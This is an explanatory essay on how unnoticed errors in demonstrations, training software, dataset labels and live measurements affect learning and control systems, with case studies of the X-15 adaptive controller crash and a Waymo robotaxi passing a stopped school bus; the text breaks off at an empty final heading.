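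In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) rate each demonstration by comparing its gradient with those of a few known good ones. They tested the method on 100 recordings of a real arm grasping a banana, 40 of which were failures. The policy trained on the 60 best-rated recordings succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best rival filter. The method needed ten good demonstrations as a reference, and the researchers decided how many recordings to keep by counting the successes in the dataset.

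Sojib and colleagues use a score that is much easier to compute because it needs only the path of the robot's hand. They asked five older adults to teach a real arm to open a microwave, then trained a separate policy for each person. Discarding the worst-rated 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, with 20 attempts per policy. The gain ranged from 5 to 40 percentage points across the five people.

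The score splits the path into slow and fast oscillations and adds up their power, on the theory that a shaky hand adds fast ones. But a standard result, Parseval's theorem, shows that the total over all frequencies is

W = T Σ |x(t)|²,

where x(t) is the hand's position at step t and T is the number of steps. As the paper defines it, the score therefore depends on the positions and the duration, not on how jerkily the hand moved between them. Following the same path at half the speed would roughly quadruple W even if the hand never trembled. Mandlekar and colleagues found that less skilled operators take longer, so duration may be the reason the filter works. If so, it could discard a careful, slow demonstration and keep a quick failure. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that smooth failures can pass.

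They also tested CUPID in simulation, where they removed half of each dataset. The resulting policies succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 58% for policies trained on all the data. Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration from the square-nut dataset made the policy worse.

### When imperfect demonstrations help

Mandlekar and colleagues added the 100 square-nut demonstrations from the least experienced operators to the 100 from the most experienced. Success fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for plain behaviour cloning, but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for a policy that remembered earlier observations. The second policy may have benefited from the variety or from having twice as much data. It did better still with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, succeeding 84.0% of the time.

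A clumsy demonstration can also show the robot how to recover. If an operator misses a grasp, backs off and tries again, the recording covers a situation that a perfect demonstration never reaches. Learning from such recordings can keep small deviations from growing, and Sojib and colleagues give this as a reason not to discard a demonstration just because the task failed. But the policy also learns the miss. Keeping only the useful part would require scoring segments of each recording, and the method of Lee and colleagues accepts or rejects whole recordings.

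Some apparent detours are necessary. When the Maniformer team's operators made the robot lean over and look for the hidden block before reaching, the policy chose the correct arm in all 30 trials, and its success rate on the whole task rose from 33% to 60%. A filter that favoured short paths might have discarded these demonstrations.

Better equipment can prevent mistakes without anyone having to judge the recordings afterwards. The Maniformer team let operators steer the robot's head and wheels with a headset while software controlled its waist. The median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table fell to 16.7 seconds, from 35.7 seconds when operators controlled everything by hand. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) describes software that adjusts an operator's commands to fit the limits of the task before the robot carries them out. This can keep bad movements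 out of the training data, but the dataset will then contain fewer examples of recovering from them.

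## Programming and labelling mistakes that raise no alarm

Anyone who watches a recording can see a robot drop a bowl too early. Mistakes in the software that carries data to the learning program are harder to see, because each wrong value looks like an ordinary number. For example, the phone-packing fleet might have stored a late movement with an unrelated picture. Labelling mistakes are similarly hard to see, because nothing in a picture shows that an annotator forgot to mark a motorcycle.

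### One learning step with a wrong value

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs, the environment and the trainer. The environment is either a simulator or the software that runs the real robot. It carries out actions and sends back observations, rewards and a message when an episode ends. The trainer chooses the actions and updates the policy. They may run on different machines and be written in different languages.

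To judge an action, many trainers calculate

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action, r is the reward, and V is the trainer's estimate of the discounted reward still to come. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely.

An episode may end because the robot falls. No reward follows, so the trainer leaves out γV(s′), the discounted estimate of future reward. An episode may also end because it reaches a time limit set by the researchers. The robot could have continued, so the trainer should keep the term.

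Suppose the last step before the time limit has r = 1, γ = 0.9, V(s) = 8 and V(s′) = 8.5.

| What the trainer receives | Calculation | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 + 7.65 − 8 | 0.65 |
| The old observation instead of the new one | 1 + 7.2 − 8 | 0.2 |
| A reward of 0 | 0 + 7.65 − 8 | −0.35 |
| The time limit reported as a fall | 1 + 0 − 8 | −7 |

The dropped reward makes a good action look slightly bad, and the misreported ending makes it look disastrous. All four results are valid numbers, so neither program reports an error.

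### What learning curves miss

Engineers often take a rising learning curve, a plot of the robot's return during training, as evidence that the connection between environment and trainer works. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested how reliable this evidence is by training policies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running on two legs, hopping on one, and pushing an object with a seven-joint arm.

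They inserted up to 23 faults into the connection and two into the trainer's log. Some faults replaced an observation, an action or a reward with zero, with the previous step's value, or with a value from another copy of the simulation running in parallel. Others rounded a number, signalled the end of an episode that had not ended, misreported a real ending or skipped a step. Each fault changed one value, 1% of the values it could affect, or all of them, and the pendulum runs included two more levels. They ran each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 900 runs with a faulty connection.

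One check flagged a run if its return did not rise by a minimum amount that the researchers had fixed in advance. It caught at most 10% of runs on any task unless every value was wrong, and even then it caught only 33% to 48%. Another check flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average for ten fault-free runs. It caught at most 21% of runs unless every value was wrong.

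Ordinary variation between runs hides the faults. On the hopping task, changing one value typically moved the final return by 197 points, but the returns of fault-free runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 259.

The size of an error in a single step also poorly predicts its effect on the whole run. On the pendulum, neither check detected the most damaging error in the worked example, in which the connection reported every time limit as a fall. Part of the reason is probably that only one step in 200 ends an episode there. Invented endings at 1% of steps failed both checks with all three seeds.

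Gou and Lu then tested all 1,060 final policies, including those from fault-free runs, in 50 new episodes without faults. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored within the normal range, meaning no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. The other five were all on the pendulum and may have been unlucky seeds. The curve checks therefore missed most faults but caught most of the serious damage, flagging 106 of the 111 runs whose policies scored below the normal range.

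Most silent faults changed the run and its records more than the robot's behaviour. In 888 of the 900 faulty runs, the final weights differed from those of a fault-free run with the same seed, yet the policies usually worked about as well. These faults may matter less to an engineer who only needs a working policy, but they can mislead a researcher comparing two training methods, because a reward or log fault in one of them may look like a real difference between the methods.

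The results may not carry over to harder settings. All four tasks gave frequent rewards and supplied the state directly instead of through a camera, and every run used the same training method. Gou and Lu warn that faults may do more harm where rewards are rare, tasks are long or the robot is real. The normal range is also wide on tasks where results vary a lot between seeds, so a policy can lose some skill and still fall within that range.

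Some complete faults harmed learning but produced good logged scores. When the connection replaced every reward with zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on the pendulum, but the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. The lack of any improvement revealed the fault, but someone who saw only the final return would have inferred perfect control, much as with the short-circuited reward sensor.

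### Comparing records from both sides

A more direct check is to record every step twice. One program next to the environment records the observation the environment gave, the action it received and the result it returned. Another next to the trainer records what the trainer received and sent. Gou and Lu call the pair a step ledger, and any difference between the two records reveals a fault.

Gou and Lu define a fault in the connection as a difference between the two sides, so the ledger must catch every such fault. In practice, it caught all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they used it and identified the first wrong value in each. It raised no false alarm in 81 runs without a connection fault. It added a median of 3% to the training time on the pendulum and stored 150 megabytes per run on the hopping task. It also worked with the simulator on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation.

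Comparing the final weights with those of a fault-free run catches almost as much, but only if both runs use the same machine. Simulator results on two machines differed by about 10⁻¹⁵ at the first step, and the weights differed after training even without a fault. The comparison also missed 12 hopping runs in which the fault had changed the final observation before a fall. After a fall, the trainer leaves out the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′), so it never used the changed observation.

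The ledger cannot detect an error inside the environment. If a satellite's gyroscope has a constant offset, both records contain the same false reading. The ledger also does not check the trainer's log. For that, Gou and Lu recommend keeping a separate count of episodes and returns next to the environment.

### Faults in published software

Faults like these also occur in practice. Gou and Lu found some while testing software, including their own, and collected others from developers' reports.

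| Software | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation got a reward of 0 instead of its real one |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards earned during an opponent's move disappeared |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | Some continuous actions became whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Data from the next episode overwrote the last observation |
| MAPPO's connection to the game SMACv2 | The trainer learned from filler steps recorded after an agent had died |
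| Gymnasium 1.3 | The log left out the first reward of most episodes |
| CleanRL with Gymnasium 1.3 | The log recorded no episodes |
| RLlib 2.53 | The log showed one agent's return instead of the total for several |
| Gou and Lu's own specification | A program written from it produced a logged return of 0 |

The Gymnasium fault appeared only in one of the library's modes for restarting episodes. To demonstrate it, Gou and Lu built an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive steps and then stops. Each episode has a return of 15 and a length of 5, but the log showed 14 and 4 for episodes after the first in each copy of the environment. Version 1.4 fixed the fault. CleanRL was designed for an older version of Gymnasium, and its log was empty because the two programs were incompatible.

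### A wider catalogue of programming faults

Programmers also make mistakes outside the connection. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) studied mistakes in software that uses neural networks of any kind. They read 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions about three popular programming libraries, and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. From these they collected 375 relevant reports of faults and sorted them into five main categories.

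| Category | Reports from code and forums | Reports from interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37 | 160 | Wrong labels, or data that nobody rescaled |
| Model | 29 | 45 | Too many or too few layers |
| Tensors and inputs | 53 | 20 | Data in the wrong shape or format |
| Library functions | 20 | 0 | A missing call to a function |
| GPU use | 10 | 1 | A reference to the wrong chip |

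The evidence from code and forums differs from the evidence from interviews because people ask for help when a program stops. Among the faults from code and forums, 76% of those involving a wrong tensor shape (a tensor is a table of numbers) caused a crash or an error message, as did 80% to 100% of those involving wrong input, depending on the kind. Poor training data seldom stops a program. It accounted for only two of the 149 reports from code and forums, compared with 60 of the 226 from interviews.

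Even data in the wrong format can go unnoticed. One developer loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers. Of these, 95% had encountered problems with training data, more than for any other type of problem. Among the respondents who rated these problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to find and fix.

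None of the five categories specifically covers the connection between an environment and a trainer. Humbatova and colleagues also count a human mistake as a fault only if it makes the system's behaviour inadequate for its task. By that definition, most of the silent faults in Gou and Lu's runs would not count, because the policies still performed normally. A taxonomy based on behaviour is useful for testing a product, but it leaves out mistakes that spoil only the records of an experiment.

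### Missing labels in driving data

A step ledger works because two programs handle the same value. A label usually has no second record unless someone pays for one.

Self-driving cars learn to recognise their surroundings from pictures and laser scans in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and named its type. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* and identified 18 recurring types of annotation error, from badly drawn boxes to vague instructions. One team used an American list of object types that did not include trams. In another case, annotators consistently mislabelled red cars. Some instructions did not specify whether to count a pedestrian on a scooter, and others were 140 pages long.

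In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) audited two driving datasets that professional companies had labelled, a public one from the ride-hailing company Lyft and an internal one from the researchers' own organisation. They found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they checked. In a single 15-second scene from the internal dataset, annotators had missed 24 objects.

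One missed object was a motorcycle close to the car. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second, and the organisation's first internal audit had missed it too.

Their search tool runs a trained detector, a program that draws its own boxes, over the laser scans. It looks for objects that the detector follows from one scan to the next but no person labelled, then ranks them by how plausible their size and speed are. A two-metre-long car that jumps 50 metres between scans would rank low. The tool found 18 of the 24 missing objects. Among its ten highest-ranked suggestions per scene, 69% were real errors in the Lyft data and 76% in the internal data.

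In a larger check, described in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) instead had people search the pictures in four public datasets again, with at least 11 people judging the type of each object. In KITTI, a driving dataset, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. This overstates the number of mistakes because the original annotators had deliberately marked some areas to be ignored. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose type was clear to most annotators, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of the original total in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes, another driving dataset. Wrong object types were rarer in both.

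### What bad labels do to a detector

Training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so an unlabelled car becomes a negative example for the car class. *An Iterative Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) explains this effect for objects in general.

Detectors can tolerate many missing labels if the omissions are random. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019), removing half of the training boxes at random lowered a detector's score only from 0.629 to 0.518. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) helps explain this. During training, its detector repeatedly learned from labelled objects to find unlabelled ones of the same type, then suppressed those detections after training on the pictures where the labels were missing.

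Penquitt and colleagues took detectors trained on the original KITTI labels and scored them against the fuller labels. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects accurately with few false alarms, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 for one detector and from 74.7 to 26.7 for another. It rose from 29.2 to 39.4 for a detector with no special training on KITTI. This suggests the trained detectors had learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out. But the researchers did not retrain any detector on the fuller labels, so they did not measure how much that would help. Few large, clear objects were missing from the original labels, so most of the drop probably came from small objects and from boxes drawn differently.

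*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of misplaced labels directly, by training a model to draw lane lines and road edges from camera pictures. Carmakers could get labels for this task cheaply by matching pictures from customers' cars to an existing map. But if a car's estimate of its own position is wrong, the map lines end up in the wrong place.

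| Training labels | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Correct | 45.8 |
| Half displaced by up to 2 m and turned by up to 1° | 43.1 |
| All displaced by up to 2 m and turned by up to 1° | 38.9 |
| All displaced by a smoothly wandering error of up to 2 m, with the heading following the false path | 27.0 |

The researchers tested every model on correct labels. Doubling the share of bad labels more than doubled the loss, from 2.7 points to 6.9, so the correct labels had limited the damage from the bad ones. Heading errors can be especially damaging because their effect grows with distance. An error of 1° in the car's heading misplaces a lane line 30 metres away by about half a metre. In the worst case the predicted scene lost its structure, but the model's lines were still closer to the truth than the labels it had learned from, because the displacements had no preferred direction and partly averaged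 out.

Some real labelling errors tend to shift boxes in one direction. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found that annotators had fitted boxes to laser points without allowing for when the scanner recorded them. A rotating laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second per turn, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. If the laser hits that car 30 milliseconds after the official time of the scan, the box ends up 0.9 metres too far forward.

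In ten scenes from each of three datasets, the boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel and more for faster vehicles. They tended to be too far forward in one dataset and too far back in the other two. A detector trained on such boxes would probably copy this systematic error. Justo Miro and colleagues added random displacements of similar size to the test labels, which lowered an existing detector's average precision from 30.5 to 26.0. They did not retrain a detector, so this result shows only how label errors affect evaluation.

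### Random omissions and consistent ones

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them trams, and annotators fail to label 100 of the vehicles. If they miss vehicles at random, a detector cannot predict which ones will lack a label, so an ideal detector would give every vehicle a confidence of 90%, still far above background. If they instead miss all 100 trams, the ideal detector learns to ignore trams, giving them a confidence of 0% and all other vehicles 100%.

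Lowering the confidence needed to report an object helps only when labels are missing at random, so no useful threshold recovers the trams. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) describes a detector trained with 30% of the labels for each type of object removed at random. It still ranked objects well, but its confidence values had changed, so the paper advises choosing a new threshold for each type.

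Studies of brain scans, in which annotators outline tumours, have compared random and consistent errors directly. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, found that networks coped well or fairly well with unbiased errors but were sensitive to biased ones. *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019) found that performance fell quickly when the training outlines were always too small or always too large. It fell more slowly when the two errors were mixed at random, because they partly cancelled. The comparison with trams is only approximate, because missing objects, unlike outlines of the wrong size, have no opposite error to cancel them.

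Consistent omissions are also harder to discover. If the same annotators label the test pictures, those labels will leave out trams too, and a detector that finds one will be penalised for a false alarm. Requiring several annotators to agree does not expose the omission if they all follow the same list. Kang and colleagues' search tool would probably also miss the trams if its detector had learned from the same labels.

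A detector trained on other data may not miss the same objects as the labels. Penquitt and colleagues used one that searches for objects by name, and listed its most confident detections that matched no original label as possible label errors. On KITTI, this simple method found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. Three specialised methods, which had done well on artificial errors, struck a worse balance between finding errors and avoiding false suggestions on both datasets.

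## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting controller

A bad measurement can change a self-adjusting controller's behaviour within seconds, which leaves no time to test the new behaviour before relying on it, as an engineer can with a detector trained on bad labels. On 15 November 1967, a controller of this kind contributed to the loss of the third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used for research at the edge of space. The crash killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

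An adaptive controller changes its settings during operation according to how the machine responds. The X-15's adaptive controller, the MH-96, used a fixed rule to adjust one number for each of the three axes of rotation. It had no training data or neural network, so it is only a simple forerunner of machines that learn during operation. But like a system that retrains on operating data, it based its settings on live measurements, so bad measurements could corrupt them.

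### How the controller set its gain

A B-52 bomber dropped the X-15 at about 14 km. The plane climbed under rocket power, coasted above nearly all of the atmosphere and glided back. A small movement of the tail surfaces turns such a plane quickly in dense air but has almost no effect in thin air. Hovakimyan, a control theorist, notes that autopilots of the 1950s needed more than a single fixed gain to handle a wide range of altitudes and speeds.

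In simplified form, the MH-96 moved the tail surfaces by an angle

δ = K(ω* − ω),

where ω* is the rate of turn that the pilot wants, ω is the actual rate and K is the gain. If L is the effect of the surfaces on the plane, the strength of the whole loop depends on the product KL. When KL is too small, the plane responds sluggishly. When it is too large, each correction overshoots and the plane shakes. The highest usable gain, called the critical gain, is therefore roughly proportional to 1/L.

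The MH-96 looked for the critical gain without measuring the air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability, then kept the resulting small oscillation below a preset size. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the mechanism. A filter picked out movements near the loop's natural frequency, a circuit compared their amplitude A with a reference A₀, and a motor adjusted the gain. As a formula,

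rate of change of K = c(A₀ − A),

where c is a positive constant.

The system flew 65 times with only two lasting faults that affected its performance, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. But the rule works only if A reflects how close the loop is to instability. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements can contain the same frequency, which raises A and lowers the gain unnecessarily. When little was moving, slack in the control linkage absorbed the small movements, so A stayed low and the gain drifted above its critical value. The controls then shook when a larger movement took up the slack. Engineers found this problem in a ground simulator and made the gain drop faster once shaking began.

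### From an electrical fault to a spin

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from NASA's records.

| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's motor begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
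| 2:58 | He switches to direct control of the thrusters |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The plane leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The control surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
| 4:47 | The plane starts to break up |

The arcing motor drove a right-wingtip probe that nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Thompson and Welsh report that noise from the motor repeatedly pushed the controller's gain below its critical value and slowed its return.

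This also affected the small rocket thrusters that steer the plane where the air is too thin for tail surfaces. The MH-96 switched them on when the gain was high, which normally meant thin air. According to Dennis Jenkins's history, published by NASA (2015), the disturbance kept the thrusters from engaging as they should have. Adams got little response from his usual stick and switched to a separate one that fired the thrusters directly.

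Adams then seems to have misread his main instrument. Its vertical needle normally showed sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the direction of flight, but he had switched it to show roll error for an experiment. After the crash, Johnny Armstrong and Jack Kolf compared cockpit film with the flight record and found that Adams's thruster commands would have reduced the sideslip if the needle had been showing it. Because it showed roll error, the commands turned the nose further off course.

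The misreading is well supported, but it does not explain how the drift began. The nose started to move during the wing-rocking, more than a minute before Adams took the other stick, and was 15° off course at the peak altitude of 81 km. Barshi and colleagues suggest that Adams did not notice because he was flying a demanding manoeuvre with thrusters that worked only intermittently. The control room had no heading display, and the ground controller told him he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported the spin.

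Accounts differ on the altitude at which the spin began. NASA's *X-15 Biographies* gives 230,000 feet (70 km), while the history gives 130,000 feet (40 km). The higher figure fits the timeline better, because a plane falling freely from the peak would need about 92 seconds to reach the lower altitude, and by then the spin was almost over.

Engineers had no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin. Adams used the thrusters and tail surfaces to counter the spin, and the plane's natural tendency to point into the airflow probably helped. The plane came out of the spin at an altitude of about 36 km, diving at 4.7 times the speed of sound. According to NASA's biography of Adams, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing.

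### Why the gain stayed high

As the plane fell into denser air, the pressure of the oncoming air rose from 140 to 1,300 pounds per square foot in about half a minute. The force on a control surface grows roughly in proportion to this pressure, so the controller's gain needed to fall to about a ninth of its value. But it stayed too high, and the surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° a second.

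Thompson and Welsh explain how the rule could fail in this way. A large, steady signal can push the electronics to their limit and hide the oscillation that the filter is looking for. Suppose a circuit can pass values only up to 10. If a steady signal of 15 carries an oscillation of 3 in each direction, the true signal varies between 12 and 18, but the circuit delivers a constant 10. The measured amplitude A is then zero, and the rule raises the gain although the loop is already unstable:

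large signal → clipped output → A too small → gain too high → larger oscillation.

The oscillation grows until the control surfaces cannot move any faster. From then on, each correction arrives when the plane is already swinging the other way, so it helps keep the oscillation going.

The same two tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement for roll. Adams needed roll control to turn the plane upright. Two earlier flights had briefly lost roll control in this way, and NASA's 1971 report says the problem recurred after the final spin. The plane broke up at about 19 km, after forces exceeded 15 times gravity.

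### Established and disputed causes

The accounts agree that the electrical disturbance degraded the controls, that the plane turned sideways and spun, and that the later oscillation led to the plane's destruction. They differ on how much of the accident to attribute to the pilot.

The accident board concluded that Adams let the plane turn off course because he was distracted, misinterpreted an instrument and possibly had vertigo. It recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and installing a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They attributed the crash more to the untested equipment and to the failure of both the aircraft's systems and the ground controllers to warn him. They thought he would very likely have survived if the controllers had ended the mission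 when the malfunctions appeared.

The flight plan gives this view some support. The *X-15 Flight Request*, drawn up for a planned date two weeks earlier, covers the failure of any damper, the part of the control system that steadies one axis. If one failed before the engine shut down, the pilot was to set the needles back to their normal display, fly a flatter path and shut the engine down at the usual speed. The needle that Adams misread would then have shown sideslip. NASA's history reports that the dampers dropped out about a minute after launch, while the engine was still running, and that Adams reset them and carried on. The plan does not specify whether a fault that the pilot could reset counted as a failure.

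The controller's share of the blame is also easy to overstate. A photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller" but omits everything that happened before the dive. Barshi and colleagues hold the controller's oscillation responsible for the final break-up. They add that Adams should have switched the MH-96 off when he took direct control of the thrusters, and that this would probably have prevented the oscillation. But switching it off would have carried its own risk, since a successful re-entry without artificial stabilisation was unlikely, according to NASA's 1971 report.

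In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) describe the loss of control as inevitable after the pilot's decisions, but trace those decisions largely to electrical, control and instrument failures. On their account, the machine's faults partly caused the pilot's error, so dividing the blame between them would be misleading.

### A modern controller in a simulated X-15

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked how the MH-96 might have caused the instability and whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better. They simulated the plane's motion and a reconstructed MH-96, as detailed in their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. An automatic program replaced the pilot and followed a planned altitude and speed. After 80 seconds, they cut the effectiveness of one of the two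 tail surfaces by 80%.

With the MH-96, the simulated plane drifted about 15° off course, left its planned path near the peak and went into a rolling dive while the controller's gain oscillated. With the modern controller, the plane completed the flight almost as well as it did without the fault, although its control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods. The modern controller combined a conventional controller, designed for ten points along the flight path, with an adaptive part that could add corrections.

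The experiment shows that one severe fault can make a model of the MH-96 lose control while a modern design keeps it, but not that this fault caused the crash. The real disturbance was electrical noise that lasted less than three minutes, whereas the simulated control surface never recovered. The model had no thrusters, which were the main means of steering near the peak, and no pilot who could misread an instrument needle. It also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because they had no recorded flight data, but Thompson and Welsh had published some of these data in 1970.

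Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller is therefore too strong. The mathematical guarantee behind the design is also conditional. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that the motion stays within bounds if the commands change slowly enough.

### Parameters that drift

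Control theorists know a slower version of the same problem as parameter drift, in which a disturbance gradually moves an adaptive controller's settings even though the machine has not changed. The scalar plant from earlier, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), can show how. Let the controller apply u = −Kz, where z is the sensor reading. Written this way, any K between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the plant. An engineer who does not know the coefficient 1.2 might let the controller strengthen itself at every step:

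new K = old K + γz²,

where γ is a small positive number. With a perfect sensor, z shrinks to zero once the plant is stable and K stops changing. With a noisy sensor, z² stays positive on average even if the noise has zero mean, so K keeps rising. If K starts at 0.7 and the noise alone adds an average of 0.001 per step, K passes 2.2 after roughly 500 steps. The deviation then grows, and K rises faster still.

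One safeguard is to limit the parameters. In this example, a cap of 1.5 would keep the plant stable. Dydek and colleagues' controller uses a softer limit, which pulls the parameters back when their combined size exceeds a chosen maximum. The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but a maximum high enough for thin air was far too high for dense air. Lowering the limit as the air became denser would have required the air measurements that the designers wanted to avoid.

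Another safeguard is to pause adaptation when the data are uninformative. The controller can ignore readings no larger than the usual noise, though this leaves small real errors uncorrected. It can also stop adjusting when nothing is moving or when a signal has reached its limit. But a pause preserves whatever setting is in place, so in the X-15's dive it could have frozen the gain at a dangerously high value. Dydek and colleagues instead estimate how much of the error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits, and adapt only to the rest.

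A fixed fallback controller can take over when adaptation fails. The MH-96 had fixed-gain channels running alongside the adaptive ones, with gain low enough to be stable in most dense air. These channels kept the total gain from falling too low but could not stop the adaptive channels from raising it too far. To protect against the oscillation, the system would have had to disconnect the adaptive channels and leave the fixed ones running. It would have needed a signal from outside the gain-setting circuit to do this, for example from a monitor that detected control surfaces moving back and forth at full speed.

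## A remote operator's wrong answer to a Waymo robotaxi

A driverless car can act on a mistake by someone hundreds of miles away. Robotaxi companies keep remote operators on call to answer queries from their cars' software. On 12 January 2026, an operator gave a wrong answer to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

The operator's error occurred at runtime. The published accounts do not say that the answer entered any training data, so the case shows how human error can affect a machine's decision but not how it corrupts learning. Other systems do learn from human corrections, and a similar wrong answer could corrupt what they learn.

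### The question and the answer

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Shortly before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus had stopped on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs used to stop traffic, were out. The empty Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

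Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane beside the Waymo, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the question. However, the NTSB gives only the order of events and does not describe what the agent saw or how confident the software was before it sent the question. The safety engineer Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

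### A recall for a different fault

Waymo cars had already been passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025 for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the behaviour to an August software release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way, and an older feature meant to keep it from blocking buses made it drive on. That feature had not caused this problem until the predictions it relied on changed.

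Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. But the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The district had asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it considered its fixes sufficient.

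The January event probably had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped, sent the remote agent a question, and moved only after the agent answered, so a fix to the feature about blocking buses would not have prevented the event.

In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the regulator may have counted incidents over a longer period afterwards. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 21 in the ten months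 after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen by almost 80%. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rate because the regulator kept the total confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation requires a witness or a camera. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

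### Advice that the car can refuse

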